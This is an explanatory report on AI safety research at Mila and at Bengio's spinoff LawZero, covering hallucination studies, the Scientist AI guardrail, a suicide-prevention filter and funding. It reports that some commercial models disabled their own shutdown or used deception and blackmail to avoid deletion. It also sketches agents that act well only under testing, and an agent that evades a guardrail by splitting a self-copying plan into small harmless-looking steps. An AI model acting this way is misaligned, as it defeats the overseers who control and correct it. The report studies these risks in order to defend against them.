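Mila's safety research has continued outside LawZero since March 2025, in groups at several of the institute's partner universities. Mila's professors choose their own subjects, so its new commercial projects are weak evidence of what has happened to that research. Most of the safety research deals with the faults and misuse of language models already in use, and much less with loss of control, the danger that led Bengio to change direction in 2023.

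### The professors who work on safety

The safety group at IVADO, which Bengio co-leads, is the clearest guide to these researchers. IVADO's *Accelerating Safe AI* lists 12 projects and the 16 professors who work on them. At least 12 of these professors, including Bengio, belong to Mila's faculty. Bengio works on only two of the projects, one on symbolic models and one on statistical inference, so the other ten do not depend on his research time. The list is undated, and some of the projects may have begun before the handover.

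Gauthier Gidel and Aaron Courville of the Université de Montréal, Chris Pal of Polytechnique Montréal and Siva Reddy of McGill study how attackers, who may themselves be AI agents, could exploit AI agents that use the web. Pal, Sarath Chandar and Foutse Khomh, all at Polytechnique, want to make language models' explanations of their answers more faithful, since an explanation can sound sensible without describing how the model reached its answer. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Pascal Germain of Université Laval also work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

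David Krueger, a Core Academic Member of Mila at the Université de Montréal, has the project closest to Bengio's main worry. It is a replication of AI "scheming", in which a system appears to cooperate while secretly working toward another goal. Krueger wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others. *Managing extreme AI risks* warns of "an irreversible loss of human control", and Mila lists it among the institute's publications in *Responsible AI*.

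### How models find meaning in noise

A language model hallucinates when it produces plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) asked what happens inside a model during a hallucination, and whether researchers could predict one from how the model processes its input. All five authors are at Mila. Four of them, including the professor Danilo Bzdok, are also at McGill, and the fifth is at the Université de Montréal. Sonia Joseph is also affiliated with Meta.

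Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, an additional neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept a person would recognise. The researchers fed 1.3 million images of random noise into CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. Then they ran 50,000 real photographs through CLIP and looked at which ones activated each feature most strongly.

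Although the autoencoders had learned only from noise, many of their features each responded to photographs of one recognisable kind of thing. Some of these features could also change CLIP's behaviour. When the researchers strengthened one of them, CLIP relabelled all 32 unrelated test images as that feature's concept. CLIP had evidently been using meaningful concepts even to process noise.

In a second experiment, the researchers cut up photographs and texts and shuffled the pieces. The scrambled texts activated more concepts than the originals. With word-by-word shuffling, the increase averaged 81 concepts in the most affected layer of a small language model.

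The last experiment linked these concepts to hallucinations. The team asked Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model, to summarise 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (entirely hallucinated). A simple statistical model used the concepts active while Gemma processed an article to predict whether the summary would score above or below the median. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then switched off the ten of the 16,384 concepts most strongly associated with hallucination. The average score for the worst quarter of summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

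That improvement is real but modest. A score of 0.72 is still high, and part of the drop may be chance, because the researchers had picked these summaries for their bad scores and almost any change would probably have improved some of them. The models were also small, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones may behave differently. Mila went further than the evidence in its 2025 annual report, claiming that neutralising the internal origins of hallucinations can prevent false outputs from reaching users. The general approach still matters for safety, because overseers who could read warning signs inside a model would depend less on what it writes, which would be valuable if they had reason to distrust it.

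### Safer answers from harmful data

Developers commonly train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal doesn't help a user who is confused, curious or in distress. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could answer such people informatively without helping anyone do harm. If asked how to dump industrial wastewater in a river, for example, the model should explain the consequences and discourage the user.

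The researchers took the unusual approach of using harmful answers as a source of knowledge. They started with Mistral-7B, an openly available model, and trained up to 18 small add-on modules for it, each on harmful answers in a single category, such as cybercrime or economic crime. They then froze the modules and trained a router, a component that selects two modules at each layer of the model for each piece of text. They trained the router on only 800 safe and informative answers from GPT-4, which refused about three quarters of their requests. The router learns from these examples how to combine the modules so that the result is harmless, but it adds no content of its own.

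The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers. It rated 17.4% of the original Mistral's answers as safe, compared with 90.8% for the version with 18 modules. The average informativeness score rose from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10. The original Mistral is a low baseline because it has few safeguards. Oyster-I, a safety-trained model with twice as many parameters, reached 90.6% on the same questions, though it did worse on several other tests.

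Two of the control experiments help explain the result. When the team replaced the harmful answers with refusals, the system became almost perfectly safe but uninformative. When it trained the modules on 8,000 safe answers, the system was slightly more informative than a comparable version built on harmful ones. The only advantage of harmful data is therefore that it is plentiful and cheap, as Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge.

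The system also resisted attack fairly well. An automated attacker that kept rewording its requests succeeded 1% of the time on one standard set of harmful requests and 25% of the time on another. The rates for a comparison version of Mistral were 42% and 62%. But anyone who obtains the model's files can bypass the router and use modules that have learned to give harmful answers, so the researchers restrict access to the files. A company that adopted the method would have to guard them carefully, because a stolen copy would be more dangerous than an ordinary model.

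The paper, which deals with misuse and overcautious refusals, is a clear example of a Mila group doing safety research without Bengio. Neither he nor anyone from LawZero is an author. Chandar, whose laboratory led the work, is at Mila and Polytechnique, and Maryam Hashemzadeh and Jerry Huang are at Mila and the Université de Montréal. The other two authors are at Microsoft Research, and one of them is also affiliated with Mila. Canadian and Quebec public funds supported Chandar and the students, and Mila supplied some of the computing power.

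### Measuring harm and detecting fakes

In another study described in Mila's 2025 annual report, Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and AJung Moon, of Mila and McGill, examined nearly 800 measures used to evaluate the ethical and social effects of AI. They sorted the measures by principle, by the part of the AI system each one tests and by the harm it is meant to detect. Most concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most tested only the model or its output. Few dealt with how the parts of a system interact or how a fault leads to harm. A model could therefore pass these tests and still do damage once a company connected it to other software.

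Eight Mila researchers, including professors Jean-François Godbout and Reihaneh Rabbany, created OpenFake, a large dataset for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings made with AI. Existing datasets relied on outdated image generators or covered too narrow a range. Detectors trained on OpenFake did significantly better, but the researchers warned that such datasets need continual updates as generators improve. OpenFake focuses on political material, so it addresses misuse, as does much of the work by Hashemzadeh and colleagues.

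### Safety papers at NeurIPS 2026

The count below gives a rough idea of how common AI safety research is at Mila, which can't be judged from a few good papers. It covers 50 of the more than 90 papers that Mila (2026) said its researchers would present at the main conference of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning meeting, in December 2026. The 50 papers come from Mila's poster schedule for Sydney.

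A paper counted as safety research if its title referred to preventing harmful behaviour or misuse of AI, keeping AI systems under human control, or overseeing them. The word "alignment" counted only where it meant making a model act as people intend.

| Papers in the schedule | Number |
|---|---|
| Total counted | 50 |
| Safety research under the rule | 1 |
| Bengio among the authors | 1 |
| Safety research with Bengio among the authors | 0 |
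| LawZero among the affiliations | Unknown, as the schedule gives no affiliations |

*Dialectics of Alignment* is the only safety paper among the 50. Bengio's paper, *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, is about reasoning methods, and Larochelle's is about finding research ideas that human scientists are unlikely to have.

Three other titles contain a form of the word "align" but did not meet the rule. Two are about adjusting generative models or decision-making systems to score better on a target, and the third compares vision models with the brain. Mila uses "alignment" loosely too, as in an applied project whose French name translates as "AI alignment for inclusion".

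Titles are a crude guide, so this rule probably undercounts safety papers. It would have excluded the study by Suresh and colleagues, whose title refers only to hallucinations. It also left out a paper Courville co-wrote on the inner workings of reasoning models, which could help people oversee them. Adding that paper would raise the count from one to two. The other conference papers could include several more, and some safety researchers prefer specialised workshops or write for governments.

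The count therefore suggests only that safety is a small part of what Mila presents at a general machine learning conference. It cannot show a decline since the handover without a count by the same rule for NeurIPS 2024, the last NeurIPS held while Bengio was director.

### The AI Safety Studio

Mila's most visible new safety project came from its AI Safety Studio. In the summer of 2025, Mila set up three "studios", for safety, humanity and the climate, to turn academic research into practical tools, according to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*. Charlin was interim director for most of that summer. Mila (2025) announced the safety studio's first project on 10 October. The project received money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and was meant to protect chatbot users in psychological distress, especially young people.

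Simona Gandrabur, who leads the Studio, chose the subject. She told BetaKit (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*) that when she joined Mila that summer, she proposed redirecting its existing research toward the problem. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said. Families had begun to sue chatbot companies after suicides, and researchers and clinicians were reporting users who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot or lost touch with reality. Gandrabur partly blames training that rewards a model for keeping users engaged, which can make it flatter them and echo their beliefs.

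Chatbots' built-in safeguards tend to weaken over long use, so the Studio decided to build filters outside the chatbot. A separate model can check the user's message before it reaches the chatbot and the reply before it reaches the user. If it detects danger, the software can block the exchange, reword the reply or direct the user to help.

The first version, released on 9 July 2026, does less than that. Mila built it with ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source safety tools, and called it a pilot (Mila, 2026). It checks only the chatbot's replies, one at a time, for encouragement of suicide or instructions for it. It is a modified version of BERT, a small language model, and runs on an ordinary computer, so a developer with little money can add it to a chatbot. Developers can adjust how strict it is.

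ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports two tests of the filter. On 1,200 artificial examples, it scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. On a smaller set that people wrote using indirect or coded language, it caught about 89% of the dangerous replies. The second result is probably a better guide to actual use, because the artificial examples are likely to resemble those the filter was trained on.

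Neither test used real conversations. Gandrabur told BetaKit that the hardest part was finding data on how conversations drift toward psychosis, often over months. The filter examines one reply at a time, so it addresses the most explicit part of the danger but cannot detect this drift, which worried Gandrabur at the outset. Mila and ROOST acknowledge this limit and plan versions that examine longer conversations and users' messages.

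This work and research on loss of control make different assumptions about the AI system. A chatbot that encourages suicide need not have any goal of its own. People can recognise a harmful reply, so researchers can produce thousands of examples and train a filter on them. A rogue AI, which pursues its own goals, may behave well only while its developers are testing it. Researchers have few realistic examples of that, and a capable enough system might learn to get past a filter. Like a filter, LawZero's proposed Scientist AI could check another system from outside, but it would have to judge whether a plan is dangerous, which is far beyond the ability of a small classifier for replies about suicide.

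The Studio's stated priorities also include alignment research and tests of AI agents over many steps, both of which could contribute to work on loss of control. Its filter is still the more immediately useful kind of safety work, because people are already being harmed.

### Why safety is not a separate priority

Mila's *Strategic Priorities* lists safety under responsible AI, one of six headings, where the aim is to make algorithms "safer, fairer and more trustworthy". Mila's *Responsible AI* page says researchers explore ways of "aligning and controlling AI systems", alongside bias, privacy and the use of AI against human trafficking. So the institute's research includes loss of control as one subject among many.

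Mila has not explained why it puts AI safety under responsible AI instead of giving it a separate heading. The most likely reason is that the headings are meant to present its work to the public and to partners, and most of them are areas of application, such as health or robotics. Deep learning, the institute's speciality, has no heading either. Responsible AI was also an established subject at Mila long before Bengio turned to catastrophic risk, so it was a convenient place to put the newer field.

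The lack of a safety heading is poor evidence that Mila neglects safety or that Larochelle made it a lower priority, since Mila can have safety projects and professors without one. The omission does suggest that Mila has not made safety central to its public identity the way LawZero has.

The broad heading also makes safety research harder to find. The *Responsible AI* page lists more than 90 faculty members as researchers who explore the subject. They include Krueger but also David Rolnick, whose best-known work applies AI to climate change. Readers such as donors or applicants can't tell from the list how many people at Mila work on preventing serious harm from AI, or who they are.

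### Safety posts outside the directorship

Two of the professors on that list hold posts more clearly connected to safety. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR with Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. CIFAR announced their appointment in December 2024, three months before Bengio stepped down, so it was not a consequence of the handover (*Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed co-directors of the CAISI Research Program*, 2024).

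The post gives Régis influence over funding as well as ideas. The programme began with C$27 million in federal funding and, according to The Logic, set out to answer some of the questions in Bengio's International AI Safety Report. But *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that Régis and Papernot decided to focus at first on known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term danger that AI far more intelligent than people could threaten humanity's survival. Their early grants funded projects on subjects such as misinformation and the safety of AI in scientific discovery.

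This choice probably affects Mila's research more than the wording on its website does. Professors need grants to pay students, so a funder that favours research on present risks will tend to get more of it. The AI Safety Studio's first project, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute pays for, is consistent with this.

AJung Moon, who worked on the study of ethics measures, received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in November 2026. According to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, Moon develops methods for evaluating the safety of AI systems, including robots, before they are deployed. Aviation and car manufacturing have long had such methods, but AI and robotics still lack widely adopted ones. Her approach considers the whole machine and its surroundings, which most of the 800 measures left out. She works on safety in the engineering sense, which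 concerns accidents more than rogue AI.

### Where students train

Students can still work on AI safety in Montreal by enrolling at a university and joining the group of a Mila professor such as Chandar, Krueger or Moon. IVADO's safety group also offers workshops and summer schools. For people already working, Mila runs a course called TRAIL (Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning), which Moon helped design.

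Early-career researchers also have a newer way to work with Bengio through MATS, a programme that pairs them with mentors in AI safety. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a session with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, hosted by organisations including LawZero, Anthropic's alignment team and the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio will mentor fellows again in the winter of 2027, with three LawZero researchers. MATS's *LawZero* lists him under both Mila and LawZero, but the stream is named only after LawZero.

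The topics are much closer to loss of control than most of the work in Mila's other groups. One is situational awareness, which here includes whether a language model can detect that someone has altered its internal activity, and whether that ability helps it predict what other AI agents will do. Two others contribute to Scientist AI. Fellows work on rewriting training text so that every statement comes with its source, which would let a model learn that somebody made a claim without treating it as true. They also study how a model can estimate its own uncertainty.

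The mentors expect applicants to know the research on AI safety and to be able to train language models. Each fellow meets two mentors for at least an hour a week and ideally produces a conference paper. Fellows do not have to enrol at one of Mila's partner universities, so some people Bengio now trains in safety research may never become Mila students. Their papers could appear under LawZero's name alone, even with Bengio as a co-author.

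## LawZero and its ties to Mila

LawZero began as a project inside Mila and is now a separate nonprofit with its own executives and donors. In July 2026, however, it still worked from Mila's building, and two of its vice-presidents had come from Mila's staff. Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million, more than five times Mila's annual income. LawZero and Mila draw on the same community of Montreal researchers and ask the same federal minister for money, so LawZero's growth could strengthen safety research at Mila or take researchers and funding away from it.

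### From a project at Mila to a separate nonprofit

Bengio started work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a profile in The Logic (Patriquin, 2026). In 2023 he had signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. When they carried on, he decided to work on a technical remedy himself. Safe AI for Humanity, the research effort he launched in June 2024, was very probably an early form of the same project, since the dates and the aim match.

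Mila's 2024-25 accounts list a "special project LawZero" that spent C$2,553,857. That would pay for about 15 people at C$170,000 each, including computing and other costs, which is close to the size of LawZero's team at its launch in June 2025. If the accounts follow the April-to-March year common among publicly funded Canadian bodies, LawZero spent all of this money before its public launch.

Mila and Bengio can both take credit for LawZero, since Bengio had the idea and Mila provided a home and administration. In its 2025 annual report, Mila described itself as "leading the launch of LawZero in Canada". LawZero gives the scientific credit to Bengio, whose research and methods set its direction.

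LawZero's co-presidents are Bengio, who is also scientific director, and Sam Ramadori, who is also executive director. Bengio gave up two other scientific directorships, at Mila and IVADO, in March 2025. The new job suits him better because Ramadori runs the organisation and because LawZero has a single research programme built around Bengio's own ideas, whereas at Mila he had to coordinate professors who chose their own subjects.

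Ramadori came from outside Mila. He had been chief executive of BrainBox AI, a Montreal startup whose software makes buildings more energy-efficient, and before that a managing partner at Walter Capital Partners and Dundee Sarea. LawZero recruited him for his experience in growing organisations. He had some connection to the institute, since Mila's advisers on responsible AI had worked with BrainBox AI on the safety of its virtual engineering assistants.

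### How Scientist AI should work

LawZero wants to build a predictor called Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true and what an action would probably cause, without pursuing any goal. Most leading AI companies are instead building agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages.

Scientist AI is a response to the way companies train chatbots. A chatbot first learns to imitate text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. Its developers then reward answers that users like, which encourages flattery. In tests, some commercial models have disabled their own shutdown mechanisms or used deception and blackmail to avoid deletion. Bengio suspects that such behaviour comes from the models' basic design and that developers can't reliably remove it afterwards. LawZero (2025) describes Scientist AI as moving "beyond human imitation"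 toward understanding and explaining data.

Scientist AI's training would begin with statements that are demonstrably true or false, such as Patriquin's examples, "humans breathe oxygen" and "the earth is flat." An ordinary language model learns how likely each sentence is to come next in a given text, whereas Scientist AI should also learn which one is true. The MATS fellows' work on sources should help it distinguish what people claim from what is true.

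The trained system would answer a question with a probability. Often several explanations fit the available data, and the usual rule in Bayesian statistics is to consider all of them, giving each a weight according to how likely it is. With two possible explanations, A and B, the calculation for a proposed action is:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm if A) + P(B) × P(harm if B)

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computers is about to delete a folder of old files. There is a 90% chance that the files are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 10% chance that they are the company's only backups, in which case the chance of serious harm is 60%. The total probability of serious harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6.1%. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would estimate 0.1%.

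To use Scientist AI as a guardrail, a company would place it between the agent and the outside world:

1. The agent proposes an action but cannot yet carry it out.
2. Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm.
3. Ordinary software compares the estimate with a threshold that people have chosen.
4. The software blocks the action if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise lets the agent proceed.

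With a threshold of 1%, the software would stop the agent from deleting the folder. Users have to choose the threshold themselves, because a predictor can't determine how much risk is acceptable to them. A company might accept a 1% chance of losing some files, but nobody should accept the same risk of helping to start an epidemic.

Hemmadi (2025) explained in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that Scientist AI would have no goals and no memory. A system without goals has no reason to mislead its users or resist a shutdown, and one without memory could not easily carry out a plan across conversations. LawZero also hopes to use it for scientific research, including drug discovery, where a system that proposes explanations and estimates how likely they are would be useful apart from any role as a guardrail.

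### The safety case of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper that offers a new mathematical framework and a formal safety case for Scientist AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. Patriquin writes that Bengio and his co-authors argue that training on true and false statements makes the model "epistemically honest". Such a model would report what it takes to be true, and no undisclosed aim would influence its answers.

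A model with a hidden goal could pass every test, but a mathematical argument could in principle rule out such a goal in any model that meets certain conditions, however capable the model is.

The conditions are hard to meet. Mathematical results about prediction usually concern an ideal predictor, but a trained neural network only approximates one. The approximation may be excellent on average and still fail in rare cases, which a hostile agent would look for. Scientist AI also needs training statements that are correctly marked as true or false. Statements about oxygen are easy to mark, but statements about whether a certain action would harm people are much harder.

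A guardrail needs to be accurate as well as honest. Even a complete proof that Scientist AI has no hidden agenda would not show how often its estimates of harm are wrong.

Most of the system does not exist yet. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia and called them essential for "training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale". So it was still working on those components more than three weeks after announcing the safety case. Catherine Saine, its vice-president for development and operations, told Patriquin that LawZero saw "multiple pathways" for how people would eventually use the system.

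LawZero's immediate plan is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. Saine also imagines working with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build LawZero's methods into their systems, and perhaps one day offering a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. There could be a market for the guardrail because insurers are reluctant to cover losses caused by AI and customers would like a reason to trust the technology. Ramadori said his colleagues would celebrate if competitors' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

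### Can the guardrail keep up with the agent?

The most serious problem with LawZero's plan may be that a guardrail can block only the harm it predicts. An agent could propose a hundred small steps, each harmless by itself, that together let it copy itself to another company's servers. If Scientist AI is less capable than the agent, it may give every step a low probability of harm and allow them all. Its lack of memory makes this more likely, unless the software supplies the agent's earlier steps with each new one. Companies also spend far more on agents than LawZero can spend on checking them, so the difference in capability could grow.

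Defenders of Scientist AI can reasonably reply that judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, just as checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving it. The guardrail also doesn't need to understand every plan. If it can't determine what a strange sequence of commands would do, it should give some weight to dangerous explanations, as in the example of the backups, which may raise the estimate above the threshold. LawZero could also narrow the gap by adapting the companies' own models instead of training a rival from scratch, an approach close to the one Saine describes.

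The reply works better for plans that look strange than for harmful plans that look ordinary, which the guardrail would confidently misjudge. Blocking everything unclear would also stop a lot of unfamiliar but useful work by agents. A company losing business to a less careful competitor might raise the threshold until the guardrail hardly ever intervened.

The approach therefore seems to need a predictor nearly as capable as the best agents, and to need companies or laws to keep the threshold low. LawZero can work on the predictor if it has enough computing power, but it has much less control over the threshold. The need for computing power helps explain why it has asked governments for so much money.

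### What Mila still provides

LawZero and Mila both say that Mila incubated LawZero and is now its "operating partner". Neither LawZero's notice of Ramadori's appointment nor Mila's annual report defines the term. Judging by what the two organisations have shared, it probably covered administration more than research:

- **Accounts.** Mila recorded LawZero's spending and revenue, separately from its own, during at least part of the incubation.
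- **Legal work.** Justine Gauthier was responsible for Mila's legal affairs, corporate governance and AI governance. She has been involved with LawZero since its inception at the institute, so she very likely did its early legal work while Mila employed her.
- **Premises.** Patriquin found LawZero on the second floor of Mila's headquarters in July 2026. Mila lists leasing among its sources of income, so LawZero may be a paying tenant.

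LawZero has since hired people to do much of this work itself. It now lists Justine Gauthier as its vice-president for legal affairs, general counsel and secretary of the board. Saine left Mila for LawZero in late 2025. LawZero now has its own general counsel, head of operations and executive director, so it needs an operating partner less than it did at launch.

The partnership may still be in force. Mila reaffirmed it in autumn 2025, when its annual report appeared. By the following summer, Patriquin was calling LawZero a "spinoff" of Mila, which is fair because LawZero has its own management but still works upstairs from Mila.

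The research ties are more personal and do not depend on any agreement about operations. Bengio belongs to both organisations and has kept his professorship and students at Mila. Many of LawZero's other researchers also have connections to the institute, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). A LawZero researcher who studied at Mila will probably keep talking to former colleagues, especially while they share a building, but contact would become harder if LawZero outgrew its floor.

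LawZero plans a dedicated computing facility in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, the companies behind Mila's computing hub in LaSalle. LawZero may be building on Mila's relationships with them, though they are also obvious choices for anyone in Montreal who wants computing power under Canadian control. The two companies could serve both LawZero and Mila without much conflict, since Mila's hub is small by 5C's standards.

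### From private donations to government money

LawZero lived on donations for its first year. Government support came in stages, and the plans for staff grew with it.

| Date | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About US$30 million raised by the launch | More than 15 researchers |
| August 2025 | More than US$35 million in total, including a Gates Foundation grant | No figure |
| February 2026 | Letter of intent from Ottawa, with no sum | Plan for over 200 |
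| July 2026 | Computing resources from Nvidia, with no value given | About 40; plan for 100 within a year and later well over 300 |
| September 2026 | Up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany | No figure |

LawZero did not disclose the size of the Gates Foundation's grant, which pays for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. Hemmadi's totals suggest it was a few million US dollars, because LawZero's fundraising had risen by only a little over US$5 million since the launch. Other backers include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

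In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to make them less dependent on foreign technology. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions LawZero's research as a possible area for future cooperation. On 19 February, Solomon said in New Delhi that Canada's government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero couldn't yet say how much money it wanted from Ottawa or in total.

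Seven months later, on 16 September, Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, announced the sum at the ALL IN conference. LawZero (2026) described it as "a commitment of up to $300M", in Canadian dollars. Riehl reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, which overstates the commitment, since LawZero may receive less.

Germany will pay half, or €100 million, according to *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an Agence France-Presse story published by Unternehmen-Heute. The German digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new site in Germany. LawZero plans an office in Berlin, so much of its growth may happen far from Mila.

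The terms of the Canadian half are less clear. LawZero plans to spend the combined funding on a larger international research team and on computing. Fortin (2026) wrote in *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio* that part of the computing infrastructure would be in Canada. Neither Fortin nor Agence France-Presse gives a period for the payments, or any results LawZero must achieve to receive them. Those details could considerably change the value of the commitment. For example, C$300 million would make LawZero a large research organisation almost at once if paid over three years, but would pay for steadier growth over ten.

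The commitment would also make governments LawZero's main funders. LawZero had raised US$35 million by August 2025, worth roughly C$48 million at the time. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount they have committed, they will have supplied more than four fifths of the combined total. LawZero has said that it chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Nonprofit status keeps shareholders out, but a government can still attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it.

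There is no public sign that either government has interfered with the research, and both ministers support its purpose. Wildberger called Scientist AI an alternative to autonomous agents that people might not be able to control. But Solomon also presented the funding as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", an aim that could conflict with Bengio's. LawZero believes AI should be a global public good, and a guardrail would do the most good inside American and Chinese systems. A government that paid for it might want Canadian or German companies to benefit first.

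### LawZero's money beside Mila's

According to its accounts for 2024-25, Mila had an income of C$57,156,621 and expenses of C$54,717,679, which left a surplus of about C$2.4 million. Those expenses do not include the C$2,553,857 for LawZero, which was then a project within Mila. LawZero accounted for 4.5% of the combined spending of about C$57.3 million.

Mila does not appear to have subsidised LawZero directly. The accounts leave out both LawZero's expenditures and the "corresponding revenues", which suggests that donors covered the costs. If Mila had paid for LawZero out of its own income, its surplus would have become a deficit of about C$115,000. The accounts might not show smaller forms of help, such as the time Mila's executives spent on the project.

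LawZero was much smaller than Mila in 2024-25, but the C$300 million committed to it in 2026 is about 5.2 times Mila's income that year and 117 times LawZero's own spending. These ratios overstate the difference because they compare a total over several years with figures for a single year, so the next table spreads the money over three possible periods. Neither government has endorsed any of these periods.

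| If the payments lasted | LawZero's total per year | As a share of Mila's 2024-25 income | The Canadian half per year | As a share of Mila's 2024-25 income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | C$100 million | 175% | C$50 million | 87% |
| 5 years | C$60 million | 105% | C$30 million | 52% |
| 10 years | C$30 million | 52% | C$15 million | 26% |

Paid over five years, the Canadian and German government funding would give LawZero slightly more each year than Mila received from all its sources in 2024-25. The Canadian half is the better comparison for Montreal, because the German half is for the German site. The Canadian half alone would still equal more than half of Mila's 2024-25 income each year.

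These figures understate the amount of research at Mila, since the universities pay its professors and much of the research cost probably never appears in Mila's accounts. LawZero has to pay its own staff and also needs a lot of computing power, which alone could use up a large part of the C$300 million. The comparison shows how much money each organisation controls, not how much scientific work it produces.

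### Does LawZero compete with Mila?

So far, LawZero seems to have added more to Montreal than it has taken from Mila. Mila lost two experienced administrators, Gauthier and Saine, but an institute of its size can replace them. Mila kept gaining professors and student researchers during LawZero's incubation and first months. But LawZero was still very small then, so that growth doesn't show what will happen as LawZero expands.

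Ramadori's plan to grow LawZero from about 40 people to 100 means hiring about 60 in a year. Even if all of them came from Mila's student researchers, the effect on Mila as a whole would be small, because they would make up about 5% of those students and many would have been finishing their degrees anyway.

LawZero might greatly affect the groups at Mila that work on AI safety. Mila has perhaps one or two dozen professors active in the field, and few young researchers know enough about loss of control to be useful to LawZero immediately. A professor such as Krueger, whose work is close to Bengio's main concern, could have to compete with LawZero for postdoctoral researchers. LawZero can offer them a large team, a famous scientific director and, soon, far more computing power than a university group is likely to have.

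But those researchers might not stay at Mila without LawZero. Companies in California and London also want people who understand AI safety, and 66% of Mila's students come from outside Canada, so many of them have no strong reason to settle in Montreal. LawZero lets them do this work in the city without joining a company that is building the systems they worry about. It may also attract doctoral students to Mila, because there is now a safety employer in the same building.

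Most of LawZero's private money was probably never available to Mila for its general research. Donors such as Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute support work on catastrophic risk and would be unlikely to fund unrelated projects such as insect identification. The one clear overlap is in donations to support Bengio's leadership on AI safety and public policy, of which Mila secured nearly C$2 million over the year, according to its 2025 annual report. Future gifts of this kind may go to LawZero instead. Mila would then lose about 3.5% of its yearly income, though most of that money was meant for Bengio's work.

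The German contribution is almost certainly an addition, because the German government would have been very unlikely to offer €100 million to a Quebec institute that had no site in Germany. Nvidia's donation was specifically for Scientist AI.

LawZero and Mila are most likely to compete over Canadian public money. Solomon announced LawZero's funding on 16 September and appeared in the news about Mila's open-source project a day later, while Mila was still negotiating its federal share. Both requests succeeded at least in part, so there is no evidence that one displaced the other. But a minister with a limited budget may find it harder to approve Mila's next request after promising up to C$150 million to an organisation that grew out of it. Officials outside Montreal might reasonably see the two as one cluster that has already received its share of funding.

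University researchers in AI safety have more reason for concern than Mila does. The Canadian half of LawZero's funding could be more than five times the C$27 million that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme started with, and all of it would support one organisation and mostly one technical idea. The money will have been very well spent if Scientist AI works, but otherwise Canada will have put most of its new AI safety funding into a single approach when it could have paid dozens of professors, at Mila and elsewhere, to try different ones.

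## Who represents Mila in international AI safety work

Bengio holds the two most prominent international AI safety posts with any connection to Mila, but he does not represent the institute in either. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, and co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Mila's staff help run the report, but the institute has no formal role in the panel. Mila also conducts its own diplomacy, mostly through Pisano, its chief executive, and Prud'homme, its vice-president for policy. This work focuses much more on research partnerships, trade and AI adoption than on safety.

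### How the International AI Safety Report works

Governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. The UK government commissioned the report and gave the secretariat to its AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, published by the report's Office of the Chair. Mila provides a second, smaller group of secretariat staff.

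More than 30 people write the report under the chair, the lead writers and the chapter leads. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the review process in the second edition. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel that governments and international organisations nominate. The writers decide which comments to accept, so a government can object to a passage but cannot veto it. The report recommends no policies.

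As chair, Bengio is ultimately responsible for the report and oversees it from start to finish. The text need not match his opinions, because it summarises research from a field whose researchers disagree about many of the risks.

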